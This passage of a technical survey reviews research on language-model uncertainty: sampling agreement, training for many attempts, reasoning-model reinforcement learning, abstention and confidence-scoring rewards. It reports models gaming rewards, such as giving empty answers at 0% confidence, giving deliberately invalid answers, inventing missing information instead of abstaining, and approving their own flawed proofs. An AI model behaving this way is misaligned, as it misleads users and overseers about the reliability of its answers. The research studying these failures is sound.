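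In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this exception matters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They then tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from each kind of error, using four open models and two sets of factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. Values below 0.5 mean the errors looked more certain than the right answers. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the samples for a self-consistent error don't vary in meaning, while those for some right answers do.

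Resampling exposes a smaller share of the errors in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors, which resampling can't expose, stayed about as common or rose slightly.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern on harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, 265,000 in all. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of the full gpt-4.1 model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. On the same questions, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. Its overall accuracy was no worse, at 52% against the full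 model's 48%. Ding notes that post-training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer, as it did in GPT-4, but did not test whether that was the cause here. A few of the questions may have ambiguous or faulty answer keys, which would inflate the error rates.

Part of the agreement came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of the majority answer stayed the same across all the orders on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Fifty samples from one fixed prompt share any bias that prompt causes, so they provide much less evidence than fifty independent answers would.

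A different model might help catch errors that one model repeats across samples. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Their classifiers, trained on the answering model's internal activations, detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Adding the activations of a second model that had read the answer raised this to 0.81–0.93.

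Ding's results on shared errors are less encouraging. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Differences in method help explain why Tan and colleagues' results look better. They counted every question the first model got wrong, including those the second got right, and they used open-ended questions, which allow many more wrong answers than the three on a four-option question.

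### Agreement between long chains

For the two models tested in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), agreement beat stated confidence on every dataset, with lower ECE and Brier scores and a higher AUROC. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found the reverse order in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They let each model reason at length, asked it for a confidence with every answer, and compared four estimates by average AUROC:

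| | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mean stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement and stated confidence, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Agreement is a coarse measure when there are few samples. Two samples either match or differ, so the share giving the most common answer can only be 1 or 0.5, and most questions end up tied. Eight samples mostly remove this problem. Even then, agreement trailed on average, though it led on a few tasks, including law and competition mathematics.

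Del and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, with the same total number of tokens. With long reasoning, agreement was a markedly weaker signal of uncertainty, while stated confidence remained about as good. They suggest that a model reasoning at length may consider and discard several candidate answers, so that one sample already captures some of the uncertainty that an ordinary model would show only across several. This fits the result for DeepSeek-R1-32B, whose stated confidence improved once it had room to reason through alternatives.

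Agreement and stated confidence still carry different information, and averaging them gave the best result for the compute used. If two chains give the same answer with stated confidences of 80% and 90%, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2, or 0.925. If they disagree and the answer chosen at random had a stated confidence of 90%, the score is (0.5 + 0.9)/2, or 0.70. With two samples, the combined score beat either signal alone with eight samples. The scores would still need recalibrating before anyone read them as probabilities.

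A smaller amount of reasoning also helped in Ding's data. When participants prompted gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step on GPQA, its average agreement barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79. The share of cases where the majority answer was right rose from 52% to 58%, a borderline statistically significant gain. Among cases with at least 80% agreement, the error rate fell from 39% to 28%.

Models can still repeat the same error after long reasoning. Ding also asked three Claude models 48 GPQA questions, ten times each. These models reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that was slightly more accurate on these questions, 20% of the majority answers with that level of agreement were wrong. With so few questions, the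 gap between the two error rates is uncertain.

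## Training a model for many attempts instead of one

Developers usually draw repeated samples from models that they trained to give one good answer. If they know in advance that a system will make many attempts, they can train the model for that instead. The training calculation then accounts for how the system is expected to answer, and developers can use it to work out how much probability the model should put on its most likely answer.

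The usual measure of success is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is right. It suits tasks where an outside verifier, such as a program's test suite or a proof checker, can recognise a right answer. Best-of-N also draws N answers but returns the one that a scorer ranks highest, and the scorer can be wrong.

### Why more attempts call for less confidence

If a model gives the right answer with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

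pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

On a single problem, anything that raises p also raises pass@N. Over several problems, a model with a higher average p can have a lower pass@N. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two models and two problems. The first model gives one answer to each problem with probability 1, and is right on one problem and wrong on the other. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@N stays at 50% for any N because further attempts repeat the same answers. The second model gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@N overtakes the first model's at seven attempts and reaches 81% at 16.

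The same formula applies to the earlier example of a question with two possible answers, of which the likelier is right 70% of the time. With one attempt, the model should always give the likelier answer. If it gives that answer with probability q and has N attempts, the expected pass@N is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)^N] + 0.3 × [1 − q^N]

For two or more attempts, this is highest when (q/(1 − q))^(N−1) = 0.7/0.3. The best q is 0.70 with two attempts, 0.57 with four and 0.51 with 16. With 16 attempts, the model should give both answers about equally often, since the verifier will accept whichever is right. The best q matches the 70% chance of being right only with two attempts, and that match depends on there being only two possible answers. Training for one attempt pushes the model towards overconfidence in its most likely answer, while training for many pushes it towards underconfidence.

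Chen and colleagues prove the general pattern in two lemmas. They assume that answers a model gives more often are at least as likely to be right as those it gives less often. One lemma sets a ceiling on the probability that the best policy gives its top answer. The ceiling falls as the number of attempts, N, grows, so a model with many attempts has to spread its probability over several answers. The other lemma sets a floor, which is 1 for a single attempt and also falls as N grows, so a model with few attempts has to concentrate on its top answer. In one case the paper plots, the top answer is right half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The bounds put the best probability for the top answer between 0.60 and 0.67 with two attempts, and between 0.35 and 0.51 with 16.

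### Four passes through the same problems

To test this prediction, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open base model from Meta, on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. They trained it to output only the final answer, without reasoning, using the standard cross-entropy loss, the same −log p used in pretraining. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they tested the model on 500 other problems.

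| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model became better at answering correctly on one attempt but much worse at finding the answer within 256 attempts. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 changed in the same way, with pass@1 rising from 5.9% to 7.9% and pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

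Cross-entropy corrects overconfidence in pretraining, where the model mostly trains on new text. But on a small training set with one fixed answer per problem, the loss is lowest when the model gives every one of those answers probability 1, and each further epoch moves it closer to that. This certainty carried over to new problems, where the probability of Llama's top answer rose from epoch to epoch, but only a small share of its most confident answers were right.

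Easy problems contributed most to the damage. Chen and colleagues calculated how another training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect performance at 256 attempts. Early in the first epoch, problems at every level improved performance, but near the end, the easiest problems made it worse.

The decline was much milder when the training data included worked solutions and the model reasoned before answering. Over five epochs, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9%. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three epochs, then fell to 60.9%. The probability of the model's most common final answer also rose less than with direct answers. This suggests that training on immediate answers produces more overconfidence than training on reasoning, but the comparison was not controlled. The researchers computed the probability of a direct answer from its tokens, but estimated the probability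 of a reasoned answer from sampled chains. They also used larger training batches with reasoning.

### A loss that fades as success becomes likely

Chen and colleagues' remedy, direct coverage optimisation, replaces −log p with

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This is the negative log of the probability that at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) extends the idea to other ways of answering. It treats each one as an operator, a rule that turns the model's distribution over answers into the distribution of the whole system's final output. Training then minimises −log P, where P is the system's probability of returning the right answer.

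A small change dp in the model's probability changes the ordinary loss by −dp/p. It changes the new loss by −(1/P) × (dP/dp) × dp. Dividing the second by the first gives the weight by which the new method multiplies each ordinary training update:

w = (p/P) × (dP/dp)

For pass@N, P = 1 − (1 − p)^N and dP/dp = N(1 − p)^(N−1), so

w = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With one attempt, the weight is 1, so the method is the same as ordinary training. With N = 16 and p = 0.1, the numerator is 16 × 0.1 × 0.9^15, or 0.329, and the denominator is 0.815, so the weight is about 0.40. At p = 0.5, the numerator is 0.00024 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the weight is about 0.0002.

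| Probability p of a right answer | pass@16 | Weight for N = 16 | Weight for N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0002 | almost 0 |

Once 16 attempts are almost certain to include a right answer, raising the model's probability p of giving that answer adds almost nothing, and the update nearly vanishes. Ordinary training would keep pushing p from 0.5 towards 1. When the number of attempts N is large, the weight on a problem becomes negligible once p rises above roughly 1/N. In their experiments with direct answers, Chen and colleagues replaced any problem whose weight was below 0.3, which kept the training batches full of problems the model had not yet learned.

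As predicted, the new loss reduced confidence. After four epochs of training for N = 256, Llama-3-8B gave its top answers much lower probabilities than after ordinary training, and larger values of N lowered them further. For each number of attempts at test time, the best model was one trained for a similar number.

### The cost to a single answer

Ousherovitch and Tewari measured this trade-off on MATH with Mistral-7B-Instruct, another small open model. They gave all versions the same two epochs of ordinary training, then continued training them with different losses, again on answers without reasoning.

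| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.8% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| Trained for N = 4 | 15.2% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| Trained for N = 16 | 14.5% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Trained for N = 64 | 13.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points for pass@1 and 2.2 for pass@64, so on its own, the drop in pass@1 could be due to chance. But the drop grows steadily with N, and other experiments found the same trade-off. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen mathematics model to succeed at least once in eight attempts, and repeated the run five times. Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a margin of about half a point.

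On any one problem, raising pass@1 and raising pass@k call for changes in the same direction. Barakat and colleagues attribute the loss in pass@1 to how training for k attempts weights different problems. In reinforcement learning for k attempts, a problem's weight is k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate on a single attempt. With k = 8, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a weight of 5.6, and one that it solves 90% of the time has a weight below one millionth. All problems share the same network, so an update that helps with a hard problem can lower the success rate on easy ones, whose weight is too small for training to correct the drop. In two small DeepSeek reasoning models, the updates that would help with the hardest problems were mostly in directions that would lower average accuracy.

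How much single-attempt accuracy a model loses depends on how developers run the training. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for eight attempts instead of one. On MATH, pass@8 rose from 37.1% to 42.6%, while pass@1 fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. When they gradually changed the number of attempts during training, both measures improved. Training can also be unstable because the reinforcement-learning weight approaches N on the hardest problems, which makes the updates noisy. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a more stable method.

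Barakat and colleagues note that single-attempt accuracy still matters in practice, because many systems have tight limits on delay or cost, or lack a reliable verifier. A model trained for 64 attempts is at a disadvantage when a user in a hurry allows it only one.

### When the system votes

Pass@N needs only one right answer among the samples, while a majority vote needs the right answer to beat every rival. Ousherovitch and Tewari approximate this by requiring at least k right answers out of N. The system's probability of success is then

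P = Σ C(N, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With N = 5 and k = 3, the resulting weight is 1.9 at p = 0.5, where the vote is still a coin toss, and 0.22 at p = 0.9, where it is nearly safe. For pass@5 the weight at p = 0.5 is only 0.16. Training for a vote therefore keeps raising the model's confidence until the right answer has a secure lead. Ordinary training goes on towards certainty, even if the right answer has a probability of 0.35 and its strongest rival only 0.1, which is already enough to win most votes.

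The measured gains from training for a vote were small. For these runs Ousherovitch and Tewari trained Mistral on worked solutions as well as answers:

- After supervised training for a vote among 16 samples, accuracy with 16 votes was 25.9%, against 23.6% after ordinary training. Accuracy with a single sample was 22.4% against 21.9%, so there was no sign of a trade.
- After supervised training for 64 votes, accuracy with 64 votes was 24.9% against 23.9%.
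- After reinforcement learning for four votes, accuracy was 15.0% against 14.4% with four votes, and 23.0% against 19.2% with 16.

Most of these differences are within one standard error, about 2 points. The weight is also less exact than for pass@N, because it ignores how the wrong answers divide the remaining probability. One wrong answer with a probability of 0.4 is much harder to outvote than forty with 0.01 each.

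### When a learned scorer picks the answer

Many questions have no perfect verifier, so developers train a second model to score the answers. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) studied this with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. Before their training, at least one of the model's 32 answers was right on 60.0% of MATH problems, but the learned scorer picked a right answer on only 26.8%. The scorer therefore picked a wrong answer on more than half of the problems where a right one was available.

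Chow and colleagues tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The first trained the model on whichever answer the scorer picked, which raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8% but did not significantly raise pass@32. The second used a perfect verifier and raised pass@32 to 67.0%, but it improved best-of-32 accuracy much less than the first did. A wider spread of answers helps only to the extent that the scorer can identify the right one. At higher temperatures, which make a model's choices more random, best-of-N accuracy fell as N grew, because the scorer sometimes gave a bad answer from the larger pool the highest score.

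Chow and colleagues also found that training for many attempts can improve a model's accuracy when it answers only once. The model trained with the learned scorer for 32 attempts improved from 22% to 26% on single answers. They suggest that drawing many samples during training exposed the model to better solutions, which it then learned to produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, could narrow the range of solutions a model produced. On a set of programming tasks, it lowered pass@16 from 61.6% to 59.8%, while training for many attempts raised it to 67.1%.

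Ousherovitch and Tewari saw both outcomes in a model that generates protein sequences, which they trained to maximise a numerical score. On one task, ordinary training had settled on a mediocre type of sequence, and the model trained for best-of-8 scored higher even with one sample (9.8 against 3.2). On a second task, the best-of-8 model scored lower than the ordinary one with one sample (5.7 against 7.3) but higher with 32 (9.9 against 8.9).

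### Spreading guesses without checking them

Pass@N counts a problem as solved if a right answer appears anywhere in the samples, and it relies on the verifier to identify that answer. At large N, a model can score well with very little knowledge. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on the 2024 problems from AIME, a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. After one epoch, the model had a pass@1 of 0.2% and a pass@4,000 of 80.5%. Picking numbers at random would give a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@4,000 of about 98%. The model's pass@4,000 fell to 35.8% after four epochs, which shows that its guesses had become concentrated, but the high score after one epoch does not show that it could do the mathematics.

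This training does not teach a model to check an answer before giving it. The models that answered directly had no chance to check, and the pass@N reward is the same whether a right answer came from careful work or a lucky guess.

Guessing widely can help a system much more when a reliable outside check tests its guesses, as in formal proof writing. Chen and colleagues trained five versions of a small Qwen model to suggest proof steps, each spreading its probability over a different number of possible steps. A proof checker tested every step. With 4,000 attempts per theorem, the best single version proved 56.5% of the test theorems, compared with 55.6% for the ordinary version. The five versions' pooled attempts, 20,000 per theorem, proved 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary version with the same number of attempts.

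Chen and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the probability a model gives an answer. Neither they, Ousherovitch and Tewari, nor Chow and colleagues asked their models how sure they were. If a model is trained for many attempts, even its answer probabilities would need to be interpreted differently. In the two-answer example, a model trained for 16 attempts should give the likelier answer 51% of the time, although that answer is right 70% of the time. Agreement between samples can serve as a confidence estimate for ordinary models, but here it would make the answer look less reliable than it is.

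A model can be trained to state such uncertainty if the reward scores the numbers it gives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then list several answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward counts the right answers in the list and subtracts the Brier score of the confidences. This penalty is lowest on average when each stated confidence equals that answer's chance of being right. One reply to a medical case listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30.

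Puri and colleagues compared this model on such cases, where more than one diagnosis can count as right, with three samples from a model trained to give a single answer and a confidence. This model gave an average of 0.77 right diagnoses, against 0.65 for the three samples, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first-listed diagnosis was right 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model. On questions with one right answer and some of the evidence removed, its coverage was 0.27, against 0.22, and its first-answer accuracy was no lower. Puri and colleagues also report that its combined confidence in the list was better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual chance that the list contained a right answer.

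## Reinforcement learning that leaves room to think

Reasoning models help separate the effect of short replies from the effect of right-or-wrong grading, because their developers gave up the short replies but mostly kept the grading.

### Training on answers that a program can check

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a response, a program checks the final answer but not the reasoning, and training makes responses with a higher reward more likely. In mathematics, the program compares the answer with a known solution. In coding, it runs the code on test cases.

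*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and repeated these steps:

1. Give the model 32 questions, with an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. Sample 16 responses to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
3. Reward each response for a right answer and, with equal weight, for following the required format.
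4. Compare each response with the others in its group of 16, and adjust the model to produce more like the better ones and fewer like the worse ones.

The algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each response an advantage,

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all 16 responses follow the format and four are right, the accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right response therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

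This reward has no term for checking, confidence or length. A habit of checking raises the average reward if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The extra tokens don't lower the reward if the response stays within the token limit, though they would under a length penalty. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful solution.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over its samples reached 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, and DeepSeek reports that the model increasingly reconsidered its work and explored alternative solutions. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training. In one published response, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots and starts over.

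### Habits that base models already have

Reinforcement learning may have amplified this checking rather than created it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found that how much a model improves depends heavily on whether, before reinforcement learning, it already verifies results, backtracks, sets subgoals and works backwards from the goal. When a model lacked these habits, a small amount of fine-tuning on them allowed significant gains. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits are a cause of the improvement.

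They also expect the task to determine which habits reinforcement learning amplifies and which it suppresses. If so, training for quick answers might suppress a model's checking without removing its ability to check, and later training could bring the habit back. Their experiments did not test this directly.

Longer responses are also an imperfect sign of more checking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in GRPO that may make wrong responses progressively longer during training. The original GRPO averages each response's loss over its tokens, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token response is penalized only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 1,000-token response. Some of the growth in length may come from this averaging.

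Counts of the word "wait" are a weak measure too, so *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o to label behaviour. The paper defined verification as systematically checking intermediate results, and backtracking as identifying an error and explicitly revising the method.

### Solving a problem and judging the solution

Even advanced reasoning models that produce good solutions often struggle to tell whether those solutions are correct when no reference answer is available, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan. Meituan's engineers therefore added a training phase in which the model judges its own attempts, and switched it on whenever progress stalled. The model then learned to solve problems faster. The report gives no figure for how much worse models are at judging their solutions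 than at producing them.

In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well smaller models judge their own solutions. They asked each model whether its solutions were right, and calculated its accuracy separately for right and wrong solutions. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, from 0 to 100. A model that approves every solution scores 0, and one that answers by coin toss scores about 50.

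| Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems | Accuracy | Self-judgement score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.8% | 36.4 |
| After GRPO | 79.9% | 54.6 |
| After GRPO with trained self-judgement | 80.2% | 83.2 |

Right-or-wrong training more than doubled the model's accuracy but left its judgement of its own work close to chance. In a second model, already trained with reinforcement learning, further GRPO raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 44.0% to 45.0%, while the self-judgement score fell from 43.3 to 38.8.

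The trained version can judge its own solution with at most one extra token, which adds almost no time. After the solution, the software reads the probability of one particular token, which training raised after right solutions and lowered after wrong ones. The method worked less well outside mathematics, where the score during training was only 65–70.

Proofs raise a further difficulty, because a right final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often mark obviously flawed proofs as valid. When they had their proof-writing model write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to mark the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors.

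The revised reward gave the proof's score a weight of 76% and the model's self-assessment a weight of 24%. The self-assessment reward is highest when the model's score for its proof matches the verifier's and its analysis is sound. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5 out of 1. A model that also gives it 0.5, with a flawless analysis, earns 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims a perfect 1, it earns at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. After this training, when the model failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof.

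### Room to think and "I don't know"

For some questions, the right response is to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary information, such as a question about a dog's medicine that gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers made the mathematics and science questions by deleting necessary context from ordinary test questions.

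A small Llama model judged whether each response abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out what was missing counted as abstaining. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the chat models they came from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when there was uncertainty in their chain of thought. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further.

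These two comparisons don't show which part of reasoning training is responsible. To investigate this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then RLVR. Post-training as a whole made the model abstain more often, except on questions with missing context, but the RLVR stage made it abstain less often.

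*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) also found weaker abstention in reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. If a model already represents a problem as unsolvable, more time to detect this would not help it abstain.

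A plausible explanation for this is that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing over abstaining. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find an answer to submit. A carefully written system prompt did increase abstention, so the models could still decline to answer, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness.

### Stated confidence after reasoning training

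Stated confidence improved in some of the same kinds of model. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with two kinds of reasoning model. The first learned by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's output, here mostly long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. The second started from a distilled model and then went through reinforcement learning. All models could write up to 32,000 tokens and had to give a confidence percentage with their answer.

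These results are for the 32-billion-parameter models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and FreshQA tests knowledge of facts that change over time.

| | Chat model | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME** accuracy | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| ECE | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| **GPQA** accuracy | 39.4% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
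| ECE | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| **SimpleQA** accuracy | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| ECE on attempted questions | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| **SimpleQA and FreshQA** questions not attempted | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

On the reasoning tasks, much of the fall in calibration error comes from higher accuracy. Accuracy plus ECE again gives an estimate of mean stated confidence. On GPQA, this estimate is about 81% for the chat model, 84% after distillation and 81% after reinforcement learning, so confidence stayed about the same while accuracy rose. On AIME, the estimate rises from 85% to 90% with distillation, but reinforcement learning then makes the model more cautious, lowering the estimate to 70%.

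The Brier score has the same problem. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that if the mean and spread of a model's confidence are held fixed, separately for right and wrong answers, its Brier score changes linearly with accuracy. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that stated confidence became more informative, because a general rise in accuracy alone does not make confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

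Factual questions show almost none of this benefit. On the questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, accuracy was about 17% for each, and ECE was 0.59, 0.64 and 0.60. The reasoning models also attempted nearly all the questions that the chat model had declined, but they got only 3–4% of them right, so the chat model was right to decline. Their calibration error on those questions was 0.72 after distillation and 0.65 after reinforcement learning.

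Zeng and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built from a chat model, and it left only 43 questions unattempted. The loss of abstention therefore doesn't depend on starting from a base model that never learned to decline. Model size affected calibration more than abstention. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3 (0.32 against 0.52) and higher accuracy, but it also declined far fewer questions. In earlier work that Zeng and colleagues cite, however, OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions, so reasoning training need not reduce abstention.

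### Rewards that score confidence directly

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result from ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding accuracy to ECE again suggests mean stated confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100%.

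The disagreement with Zeng and colleagues may come from how long the models reasoned. The HotpotQA model averaged only 92 tokens per response on that dataset, while Zeng and colleagues tested models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Damani and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence only after it had finished answering, because it had not been trained to state its confidence.

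Their alternative asks for a confidence q between 0 and 1 with every answer and uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Whatever the answer, the reward is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing its likeliest answer. For an answer with a 70% chance:

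| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 |

The reward needs both terms. With the squared error alone, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

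A logarithmic penalty can fail even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, receives an average reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives 0. In a small guessing task, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time. This did not happen on HotpotQA, but the model there was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the one trained with the squared error.

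The reward is closely related to the threshold rule for guessing. Multiplying that rule's scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that if a model answers whenever q is at least t, adding up these scores over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. Training on stated confidence therefore prepares the model for every threshold at once.

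For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues took two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each one.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

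Training with the confidence reward made the model much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. In mathematics, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%. The gain was smaller in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained models could still give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

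Rewarding abstention helped calibration less. When Damani and colleagues gave a model half a point for "I don't know", its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, measured with a prompt that forbade abstaining. Such a reward teaches a model only to tell whether its confidence is above or below one threshold.

Later work found limits to scoring stated confidence. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that varying the weight of the squared-error term traded accuracy against calibration, and no setting consistently improved both. It instead trains a model to give higher confidence to partial solutions that are more likely to succeed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on coding tasks, models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward still stated only a few distinct confidence values, and the same values appeared on both right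 and wrong answers. It proposes reading a confidence value directly from the network, so that training can adjust it without sampling text.

The clustering may persist because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, the model learns only from the confidence values it writes during training. A model that always writes 90% or more never receives the higher reward that 40% would have earned on a hard question.

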